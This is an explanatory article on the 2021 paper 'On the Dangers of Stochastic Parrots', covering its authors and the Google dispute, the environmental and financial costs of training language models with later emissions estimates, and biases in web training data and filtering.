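# "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021): its arguments about large language models

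## The paper, its authors and the language models it discussed

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021) is a research paper about the risks of building ever larger language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its joint first authors are Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on AI ethics until December 2020. Angelina McMillan-Major, then a doctoral student in linguistics at Washington, and Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead at Google, wrote it with them. Mitchell appears on the title page as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

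The authors presented the paper in March 2021 at the Association for Computing Machinery's annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which covers the social effects of computer systems. The paper was already famous by then, because Google had tried to keep its employees' names off it and both Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs there. It also introduced the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that joins words by probability without reference to meaning.

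### What a language model is

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to predict a piece of text (a character, a word or a longer string) from the text before it or on both sides of it. For example, a model given "The trumpet would not fit in the case, so in the end Ana carried the ..." assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A good model might give "trumpet" 60%, "case" 15% and "Tuesday" almost nothing (these figures are invented).

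Developers train the model on examples instead of writing rules for it. They run it over a large body of text, the training data, and compare its predictions with the actual words. After each comparison, they slightly adjust the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that the correct word would have scored higher. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

Claude Shannon proposed language models in 1949, and engineers used early ones for speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. These were n-gram models, which predict a word from only the few words before it, usually five or fewer. To find the probability of "trumpet" after "Ana carried the", the simplest kind divides the number of times the four-word sequence occurs in the training data by the number of times the three-word sequence does. An earlier mention of a trumpet doesn't affect the result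 if it falls outside this window. A longer window doesn't help much, because most long sequences never occur in the data. More data did help the builders of one English n-gram model that Bender and colleagues cite, which had 1.8 trillion entries. Their translations from Arabic improved steadily as they added text.

Researchers then moved to neural networks, which store what they learn in parameters instead of tables of counts. At first they used these networks mainly to turn words into lists of numbers that other programs could take as input. Those programs then needed far less hand-labelled data. For example, a program for working out who did what to whom in a sentence scored as well when trained with one such system, ELMo, on 1% of the labelled examples as it had on 10% without ELMo. But making networks of that design bigger did not noticeably improve results.

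The Transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, did not have this limit. For each prediction, it computes how much weight to give each word in a long passage, so the trumpet at the start of the sentence can count for as much as the word just before the gap. Its output can stay on topic for paragraphs. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a set of lecture slides, Bender (2022) summarized the history of language models as a cycle in which developers use more data and bigger models until the scores stop improving, then change the architecture. Transformers' scores kept improving as developers added parameters and data, which set off the race the paper is about.

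A chatbot in 2026 still begins as a language model in this sense, but its developers then train it further to follow instructions and favor accurate answers. The 2021 definition therefore covers only the first stage of its training. This limit affects some of the paper's claims more than others.

### How large the models had become

Bender and colleagues measured size in two ways, by parameters and by the amount of training data. These are six of the twelve models in their comparison:

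| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| MegatronLM | NVIDIA | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| GShard | Google | 2020 | 600 billion | not given |
| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to Switch-C, the parameter count rose about 4,600-fold and the size of the training data about 47-fold. BERT learned from 3.3 billion words and GPT-3 from almost half a trillion, according to Simonite (2021) in the *Wired* feature *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 25 years to read BERT's training data and more than 3,500 to read GPT-3's. It was therefore already hard to know what was in the training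 data before the much larger models of 2020.

Some researchers instead made models smaller by compressing them after training. DistilBERT, for example, is a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that such models perform as well as the original, and sometimes better, but note that producing them still requires a large dataset and heavy processing.

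Bender and her co-authors expected language models to keep growing as long as size and performance rose together. Growth did continue, though not always in the number of parameters. None of the five newer models that Bender listed in September 2022 had as many parameters as Switch-C; the largest, Google's PaLM, had 540 billion. LaMDA, another Google model, had only 137 billion parameters but a dataset of 1.56 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Bender concluded that development had not slowed since the paper.

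The uses of language models were changing too. An n-gram model typically sat inside a larger system and picked the most plausible of several candidate transcriptions or translations. People mostly used BERT and its relatives to label, classify or rank text, and in October 2019 Google executives told reporters that BERT was helping the company's search engine handle long queries. In a later lecture on uses in medicine, Bender described this as a shift from asking which string is more plausible to asking what word comes next. GPT-3 could already write fluent prose in 2020, and OpenAI had opened it to commercial customers. ChatGPT brought such a model to the general public in November 2022, twenty months after the conference. Bender and colleagues devoted most of their discussion of harms to text generation, even though it was then the less common use. It is now the main one.

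### A review of earlier work, with an argument

The paper contains no new experiment or data analysis. Bender calls it a survey and position paper, and told UW News for *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) that the work consisted of surveying literature from many fields and pulling it together. Its reference list has more than 150 entries. A reader therefore needs to check both whether the cited studies are sound and whether the conclusions follow from them. The first is often easier, because anyone can retest a finding that a particular model produced abusive text, while the claim that the field should have spent its effort elsewhere is a judgement about research that nobody did.

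"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that training large models takes a great deal of energy and money. Rich organisations and speakers of well-served languages get most of the benefit, while the people who benefit least are the most exposed to climate change. The models learn from web text, which over-represents the views of socially dominant groups, and the datasets have grown too large for anyone to document. High scores on tests of language understanding encourage researchers to build ever larger models, but the authors hold that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning, so the scores may reveal little about understanding. Readers can't help assuming that somebody meant what a fluent text says. The combination of biased data and trusting readers causes harm: models pass on stereotypes, extremists can easily produce propaganda, and people act on mistranslations.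 The authors ask researchers to consider the energy and money a model will require before building it, to collect only as much data as they can document, to consult the people a system will affect, and to look for methods that don't depend on size.

The paper's arguments depend on each other less than this order suggests, so an objection to one doesn't weaken the others. The energy argument would hold even if language models understood everything they wrote, and the data argument would hold even if electricity were free and clean.

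Bender and colleagues ask in their title whether language models can be too big, but they do not name a maximum number of parameters or call for a ban. They ask researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction", though elsewhere they plainly hope that the field will move away from ever larger models.

### The dispute at Google

Simonite reports that the paper began in September 2020, when Gebru messaged Bender to ask whether she had written anything about the ethical questions that the new models raised. Bender had not, and the two decided to write the paper together. Bender brought in McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more colleagues from Google. They finished in time for FAccT's 7 October deadline. By Bender's account, the paper had cleared Google's approval process before submission, and the authors also sent it to more than thirty people for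 comment.

On 19 November a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it, and gave her a week. Gebru's manager had a document listing the objections but was allowed only to read it aloud to her. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, which Simonite drew on, the document said that the paper handled some topics too casually and was too bleak about the technology, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. It proposed no specific edits. Gebru spent Thanksgiving Day writing a six-page reply. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had done as instructed.

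Gebru then emailed Kacholia, offering to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she would leave after taking time to settle her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying that nothing came of them. On 2 December Kacholia turned down the offer, cited the email to the list as conduct unfit for a manager, and ended Gebru's employment immediately.

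Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave the company's side in a message to staff, which Platformer reproduced in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He complained that the paper's authors had shared it one day before the deadline instead of the two weeks Google required, and that they had ignored research on making large models more efficient and recent work on reducing bias.

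The complaint about timing does not really contradict Bender's account. Dean himself wrote that somebody had approved the paper for submission, but he objected that this happened before the reviewers could respond. The missing research is a stranger reason to withdraw the paper. Gaps in a review paper's reading are a real fault, but the usual fix is to add the references, and Gebru had asked what to change. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his own submissions for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The magazine had obtained the draft, which cited 128 works and mentioned some research on both topics, but argued that this research was not enough. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper on 22 December. They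 had completed their main reviews before the story reached the press, so the publicity can't explain their verdict.

Google and Gebru disagree less about what happened than about whether to call it a resignation. Dean wrote that Google had accepted her resignation, but Gebru told NPR (2020) that she "obviously didn't" resign. She had said that she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them and chose an earlier date; Kacholia wrote that the end of her employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". It is hard to call that a resignation in the ordinary sense, though Gebru had certainly raised the possibility of leaving. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against what they called research censorship.

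Google's motives remain unclear. Some people blamed the commercial value of language models to search and advertising, and others blamed a turf war among Google's ethics teams. Gebru pointed to racism and sexism as well as censorship, and said she did not think the paper alone had led to the outcome.

Mitchell's case was different. After Gebru left, Mitchell ran a script over her corporate email to gather evidence of discrimination. Google suspended her access in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios for *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Simonite's sources inside Google described a narrower search, for notes that Mitchell had kept herself. In *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Kahn (2021) reported that on the day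 of her dismissal the head of research admitted to Google's staff that the company should have handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity".

The final version of the paper was due on 22 January, when Mitchell was suspended but still a Google employee. Google still did not allow its staff to appear as authors, so she is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Her affiliation, "The Aether", recalls the title of Gebru's six-page reply, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". The other three Google contributors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, are not listed. Bender has since credited all seven people in her talks.

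The conference, FAccT, grew in part out of a Google-sponsored workshop first held in 2014, and Gebru had helped to organise the 2019 meeting. After the dispute, the organisers dropped Google as a sponsor. Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) interviewed her that November about language models and the environmental harm caused by data centres, which she thinks aren't really necessary.

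## Environmental and financial costs, and how to weigh them before building

The first risks that Bender and colleagues discuss are environmental and financial. They argue that larger models cost more, that the benefits go mainly to privileged people, and that climate change first harms those who gain least. Their examples are the Maldives, which will probably be under water by 2100, and Sudan, where floods in 2020 affected 800,000 people. They ask whether it is fair for these people to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody is producing similar ones for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic.

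### The 284-tonne estimate and its correction

The paper takes its energy figures from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They measured the power that processors drew while training each of several models for up to a day, then multiplied it by the full training time the developers had reported. They added 58% for cooling and other overheads and converted the total to carbon dioxide emissions at the average rate for American electricity. For example, Transformer (big), a translation model with 213 million parameters, was trained for 84 hours on eight processors that together drew about 1.5 kilowatts. With overheads, that comes to 201 kilowatt-hours, or 87 kg of CO2.

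Bender and colleagues quote emissions of 284 tonnes for a Transformer with "neural architecture search", in which a program trains thousands of variants of a design to find the best one. That is more than 3,000 times the emissions from training the ordinary Transformer once. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year, so the search would equal 57 years of one person's emissions, and the single training run about six days. Google researchers ran the search, and Strubell's team calculated its emissions from the number of training steps in Google's paper. Bender and colleagues mistakenly write that Strubell's team trained the model with the search.

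That reconstruction went wrong. In April 2021, a month after the conference, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the figure. The group included the people who had run the search, and also Jeff Dean, who had complained that the "Stochastic Parrots" paper ignored work on efficiency. They identified two errors:

- Strubell's team assumed that every variant was the size of Transformer (big). Google had searched with a smaller version, which cost 2.3 times less per step.
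- They also assumed that each step processed eight times as much text as it really did.

Correcting both reduces the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2. Patterson and colleagues then recalculated it for the Georgia data centre and Google chips actually used, instead of an average American data centre and ordinary graphics chips. This gave 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate and less than eight months of one person's emissions.

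Only the first of these steps corrects a mistake. Strubell and colleagues had set out to estimate emissions on typical equipment, and 15.2 tonnes (three years of one person's emissions) is the fairer figure for an organisation without Google's chips. Patterson and colleagues also admitted that Google's paper had spread the necessary details across several subsections.

Bender and colleagues also quote a computing cost of about $150,000 for a 0.1-point gain in BLEU, a score of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. This figure is more reliable, because it is based on the roughly 32,600 hours the search would take on Google's own chips, priced at the full public rental rate. At the discount rate for interruptible rentals, the same hours would have cost about $44,000. But the 0.1 points leave out much of the search's benefit, because it also found a design that matched the Transformer's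 accuracy with 25% less energy. Reusing that design to train the chatbot Meena cut Google's emissions by 48.5 tonnes, about fifteen times what the search had emitted.

Training the largest models still produces substantial emissions. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as one person emits in 110 years. Bender and colleagues chose a bad example, and GPT-3, which is in their own table, would have made the point better.

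The same data show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to energy use. GShard has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it used 24 megawatt-hours, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3, because GShard uses only 0.25% of its parameters for any one token. Switch-C, the largest model that Bender and colleagues listed, is also sparse, and Patterson and colleagues estimated that training a version of about that size emitted 59 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Energy use therefore rises with the amount of computation, but only loosely with the number of parameters, which "Stochastic Parrots" uses to measure size.

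### Training costs since then

Computation has kept growing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, emitted about 72,816 tonnes. The research group Epoch AI estimates 154,000 tonnes for the same model. Epoch AI inferred from xAI's vague public statements that training took 246 million processor-hours, converted that to 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and assumed that natural gas supplied all of it. Neither emissions figure comes from xAI, and outside estimates are probably uncertain by about a factor of two.

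| Training run | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Years of one person's emissions (at 5 tonnes) | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture search, first estimate | 284 | 57 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, recalculated | 3.2 | 0.6 | Patterson and colleagues |
| GShard (2020) | 4.3 | 0.9 | Patterson and colleagues |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 552 | 110 | Patterson and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5,184 | 1,040 | Stanford HAI |
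| DeepSeek v3 (2024) | 597 | 119 | Stanford HAI |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,930 | 1,790 | Stanford HAI |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 72,816 | 14,600 | Stanford HAI |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 154,000 | 30,800 | Epoch AI |

A few enormous training runs account for much of this. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated the emissions from training all 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The total was about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000, and training Grok 4 alone probably emitted more.

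Patterson and several of his co-authors had predicted otherwise in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). They calculated that good choices of model, chip and data centre had cut the emissions from training a Transformer-quality model 65-fold in two years. Their forecast covered machine learning as a whole, for which no complete emissions figures exist, so the table can't refute it. But developers of the largest models have clearly used their efficiency gains to train on a larger scale. DeepSeek v3 is the exception, with emissions close to those of GPT-3.

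### Energy per request and total demand

Bender and colleagues remark that for models in commercial use, inference might greatly outweigh training in the long run. Patterson and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference already made up 80–90% of machine learning work.

Developers have since published some figures for single requests. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text request to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television and one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. They also cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT request, which he gave without explaining how the company had measured it.

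The Google measurement is careful and includes idle machines and cooling, but it is easy to misuse. It covers only text requests and leaves out training. Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a few very demanding requests would have raised the mean, so multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of requests won't give Google's total. Their emissions figure, 0.03 grams, also credits Google for the clean power it buys. Without that credit, emissions from the electricity would be about 3.7 times higher.

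Estimates for harder requests are much larger. Stanford HAI reports figures from Jegham and colleagues, who wrote *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), for a request of about 1,000 tokens with an answer of the same length. The figures range from about 5 watt-hours for Claude 4 Opus to about 23 for DeepSeek V3.2 among the fifteen 2025 models that used the most energy. The higher figure is nearly 100 times Google's median. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because these requests are longer and outsiders can't measure the developers' machines.

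Whether inference uses more energy than training depends on how much energy a typical request takes. The electricity that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4 would power about 900 billion requests at 0.34 watt-hours each. A service with a billion requests a day would take two and a half years to use that much, or nine days if the average request took a hundred times as much energy. Stanford HAI states that inference can overtake training within months, which is plausible for a heavily used model but doesn't follow from the published figures for simple chat.

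The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That figure covers everything data centres do, not only AI. It is about 1.7% of world consumption, which the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Consumption at centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

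The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year over the same period. If that reduction applied to everything the AI centres ran, they did about fifteen times as much work in 2025 as in 2024. Major developers reported only three times as many active users, so most of the extra work must have come from heavier use per person or from training. Simple chat can't explain the increase, because answering every conventional web search with a short AI text would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Video generation and agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text answer.

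In economics, a rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. Jegham and colleagues argue that this is happening with AI, and *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for it: efficiency must improve, and demand must rise in response to the lower cost. The recent figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because the models also became more useful, which would have raised demand by itself. Whatever the cause, a falling cost per request doesn't show that the total cost will fall.

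### Who gains and who pays

Bender and colleagues give less substantial evidence about who benefits than about energy. They point out that users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa must be able to afford a device and speak a language variety it can handle. They also cite a finding that over 90% of the world's languages, used by more than a billion people, have little or no support from language technology.

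In reply, Patterson and colleagues accepted that the paper raised "several legitimate issues", but pointed to GShard, which translates 100 languages into English. Its quality improved most for languages with little training data, so Yoruba gained more than Spanish. GShard's training emissions, divided among a possible two billion users, came to less per person than those of sending one text message. This is good evidence that a large model can help speakers of poorly served languages, but it is a developer's account of its own product and doesn't cover the thousands of languages outside the 100.

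No single model makes a noticeable difference to the Maldives. GPT-3's 552 tonnes were about one part in 60 million of a year's global CO2 emissions. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of those from the electricity sector. The argument from the Maldives is therefore more about fairness than size, on the principle that people shouldn't bear even a small share of the harm from something that doesn't benefit them. That principle is reasonable, but it applies equally to most electricity use in rich countries. AI differs from most of those uses in how fast it is growing.

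Bender and colleagues argue that clean power doesn't solve the problem, because data centres take green energy away from other uses. Patterson and colleagues call this a fallacy, because Google's long-term contracts pay for new wind and solar farms. The IEA's account of 2026 supports Bender and colleagues, at least for now. Data centre developers are competing for grid connections, and the agency thinks that 15–27 gigawatts of gas generation may be running at data centres by 2030. xAI appears to have trained Grok 4 mainly with power from mobile gas turbines in Memphis. Local effects on air quality, and sometimes on electricity prices, may be a stronger case of unequal harm than the paper's example of the Maldives, because the people living near the turbines can be identified.

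### Which researchers can afford to take part

Bender and colleagues also argue that high costs keep many researchers out. Strubell and colleagues had earlier reported that developing one of their own language-analysis models took 4,789 training jobs over about six months, which would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000 at cloud prices, although a single run cost at most $175. They proposed that governments pay for shared academic computing and calculated that buying the hardware for their project would cost about half as much as renting it on demand.

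Patterson and colleagues agreed that expensive training puts this style of research out of reach for many researchers. Epoch AI has since put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, more than 3,000 times the $150,000 that Bender and colleagues objected to. Of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry and one came from academia alone.

This shows only that universities can't train the largest models. They can still study the many models that developers release for anyone to download. Smaller models can also be competitive. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But academics who study a finished model depend on what its developer chose to release, and for 80 of 95 notable models in 2025, developers did not release the training code.

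### Planning before building

Bender and colleagues want researchers to weigh the environmental and financial costs before they collect data or train a model. The simplest step is to estimate and report the model's energy use. Patterson and colleagues calculate emissions by multiplying the training hours by the number of processors, their average power and the data centre's overhead, then by the carbon intensity of the electricity. Developers know these numbers or can look them up, but outsiders have to guess, and even a careful guess can be far off, as it was for the architecture search.

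Some developers followed the advice. The Google paper *Primer* (2021) reported emissions of about 2 tonnes for a new architecture search and 29 tonnes for two large training runs. Some Google staff who read early drafts of Patterson and colleagues' paper moved a large model's training to a data centre with lower emissions. Later, Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, and Google reported 1,248 tonnes for Gemma.

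Reporting a model's energy use or emissions did not become common practice. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable models and found that direct reporting peaked in 2022, when 10% of that year's models came with energy or emissions data. They also found that models whose developers had disclosed nothing useful handled 84% of the May 2025 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. According to Wang and colleagues, fewer than 0.2% of model pages on Hugging Face have the emissions field filled in.

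Reporting covers only the costs that developers can measure. For other risks, Bender and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem, an exercise that businesses often use before launching a product. The team imagines that its project has failed, works backwards to find unforeseen causes, and then considers changing or replacing the plan. Bender and colleagues see this as a way to make researchers consider a model's worst performance as well as its average scores and best examples.

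"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also recommends value-sensitive design, a family of methods for finding out whom a technology affects, learning what those people value and designing the system to support it. Direct stakeholders use the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by other people's use. If a program screens job applications, for example, the recruiter is a direct stakeholder and the applicant an indirect one. The techniques include writing scenarios about a system's effects and consulting panels of people with first-hand experience. Bender and colleagues stress that researchers should do this early, because people already committed to an idea are less likely to give it up when they learn of possible harms.

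"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives no example of a language model project that had used either method, and both are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because almost anyone might be a stakeholder. The paper argues that studying the likely uses is still informative even if nobody can cover them all. That seems right, but a harder problem is that neither method includes a rule for what a developer should do when the interests of indirect stakeholders, such as flood victims in Sudan, who are affected by every large training run, conflict with those of paying customers.

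### Captions for Deaf people

Bender and colleagues consider a case that counts against their advice. Automatic captions can give Deaf and hard of hearing people access to audio they otherwise couldn't follow, and larger language models had helped improve the speech recognition software that produces them. If researchers stop building larger models, a marginalised group might miss out on better captions.

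They first reply that large models are not the only way to improve captions. The largest ones were too slow for live speech anyway, so engineers were already looking for other improvements, and most languages lack the terabytes of text that such models need. The point about speed is much weaker now, because the energy and computing needed for a given task have fallen so quickly. The point about data is also weaker than it looks, because GShard's results suggest that a language with little text can benefit when a model learns from many languages together. One successful method still doesn't rule out others, but somebody has to find the alternative, and Deaf viewers would have worse captions in the meantime.

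The second reply applies if large models prove essential. Bender and colleagues would then treat them as a dual-use technology, keeping them for speech recognition and limiting the harm from generated text, perhaps through regulation or watermarks that make it detectable. This concedes that some benefits could justify building a large model. It also leaves out the energy used in training, where their argument began, because watermarks don't reduce it.

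Bender and colleagues note that automatic captioning software may never be good enough to replace human captioners, and that in some settings Deaf communities prefer human captions together with a sign language interpreter. A developer who consulted these communities early, as value-sensitive design requires, would learn this before deciding how large a model to build.

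## Training data: whose views it holds, and why it should be documented

Bender and colleagues argue that even a dataset as large as GPT-3's isn't guaranteed to represent a diverse range of views. In their account, web datasets favour the hegemonic viewpoint, their term for the outlook of socially dominant groups, because of who writes on the web, which pages developers collect and which pages remain after filtering.

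### Who writes, and whose pages crawlers find

Young people and people in rich countries are over-represented online, and the users of the sites that developers take training data from are even less representative. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors have found that only 8.8–15% are women or girls. Moderation can worsen the imbalance. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them.

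The Reddit figures matter less than they seem to, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, not on their comments. These young men chose the text but mostly didn't write it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, analysed a public replica of that dataset and found that 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* came top, with 1.5% each. Journalists at British and American outlets are also a narrow group, though a different one from Reddit's users.

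Developers collect web pages with crawlers, which follow links from page to page and therefore easily miss pages that few others link to. Bender and her co-authors give the example of blogs where older people discuss age discrimination. The paper doesn't measure how much text crawlers miss.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined where the pages in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) were hosted. Google made C4 from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used it to train Switch-C. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of its pages. India hosted 3.4% as many as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably exaggerate the imbalance, because a Nigerian business can rent a server in the United States. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues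 (2024), in *AboutMe*, instead looked for locations in what the owners of 10.3 million English-language websites had written about themselves. By that measure, India had the third most websites, after the United States and Britain.

### What the filters remove

Much of Common Crawl is spam, boilerplate or pornography, so developers filter it. C4's creators discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words on a list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", most of them about sex. This filter removes a gay man's blog post that uses the word "twink" as well as pornography that uses it. Bender and colleagues, who credit William Agnew with this observation, concluded that the list must weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, but they didn't test this.

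A month after the conference, Dodge and colleagues, who included Agnew and Margaret Mitchell, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages and, because these pages were unusually long, 21% of the text. Only 31% of a sample of the removed pages belonged to mainly sexual topics; others were about medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read some of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. The list therefore removed some ordinary LGBTQ writing, though most of the pages they read were offensive or sexual.

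The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These figures depend on a program that often misidentifies dialect. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 pages that the same program had picked out. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. But when Deas and colleagues used a separate program to look for grammatical features such as "he be driving", every feature was rarer after the word list had been applied. The list does therefore remove the dialect disproportionately, though 42% is a poor estimate of the share removed.

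GPT-3's developers used a different kind of filter, a program trained to recognise pages resembling Wikipedia, books and the pages Reddit users link to. They favoured pages with high scores. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this program and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A school's average score was one percentage point higher if local house prices were twice as high, if the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or if the urban share of the population was 14 percentage points higher. Together with school size and type, these factors explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

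Subject matter had a much larger effect. An opinion article about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. News from unreliable outlets scored as well as news from reliable ones, so the filter did not measure accuracy either. Lucy and colleagues found a similar pattern with filtering rules that several developers have used. The rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% from law sites. The gap between East Asia (31%) and Northern Europe (26%) was much smaller.

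Filters don't all disadvantage the same people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted how many mentions of named people each of seven filters removed from samples of Common Crawl. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
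| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The filters aimed at offensive text remove more mentions of women, as Bender and her co-authors would expect. The quality filters, which remove far more text, remove more mentions of men. These mentions show whom the text describes rather than who wrote it, but the result still counts against the claim that filtering always favours the dominant group.

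For African American Language, the evidence is more consistent. The dialect appeared in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general-purpose datasets that Deas and colleagues examined, and 13 of 16 newer filters were more likely to remove it than white mainstream English. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than tweets or rap lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online. The choice of sources may therefore matter more than the filter. Adding more text wouldn't necessarily help, because speakers of the dialect judged about half of the C4 texts in it unlikely to come from native speakers. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

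### Value-lock

Bender and colleagues also worry about value-lock, the risk that a model trained on fixed data keeps older social attitudes in use after society has moved on. For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings more quickly and rewrote articles about earlier ones to connect them. A model trained before these edits would have learned only the older accounts. Bender and colleagues doubt that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

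That prediction has not held up well. Developers now release new models several times a year, and many chatbots can search the web for recent events. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest round of an international opinion survey better than earlier rounds, at least for the countries whose opinions they matched well. The paper suggests this may be because the people who rate answers during later training hold present-day views.

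Models still lag behind changes in public opinion, however. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models to predict how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. The predictions were generally close to the latest results but tended to be several years behind. The models also captured only part of the change over two decades and rarely reproduced a reversal. Some of this lag is probably unavoidable, since a new crawl of the web still contains old pages.

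Naming a year in the question doesn't solve the problem. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict survey answers from an earlier and a later year in the same country. In 80–87% of cases where opinion had shifted, the predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from just one of them. The models could predict a country's opinions to some extent, but they had little ability to distinguish its opinions in one year from those in another.

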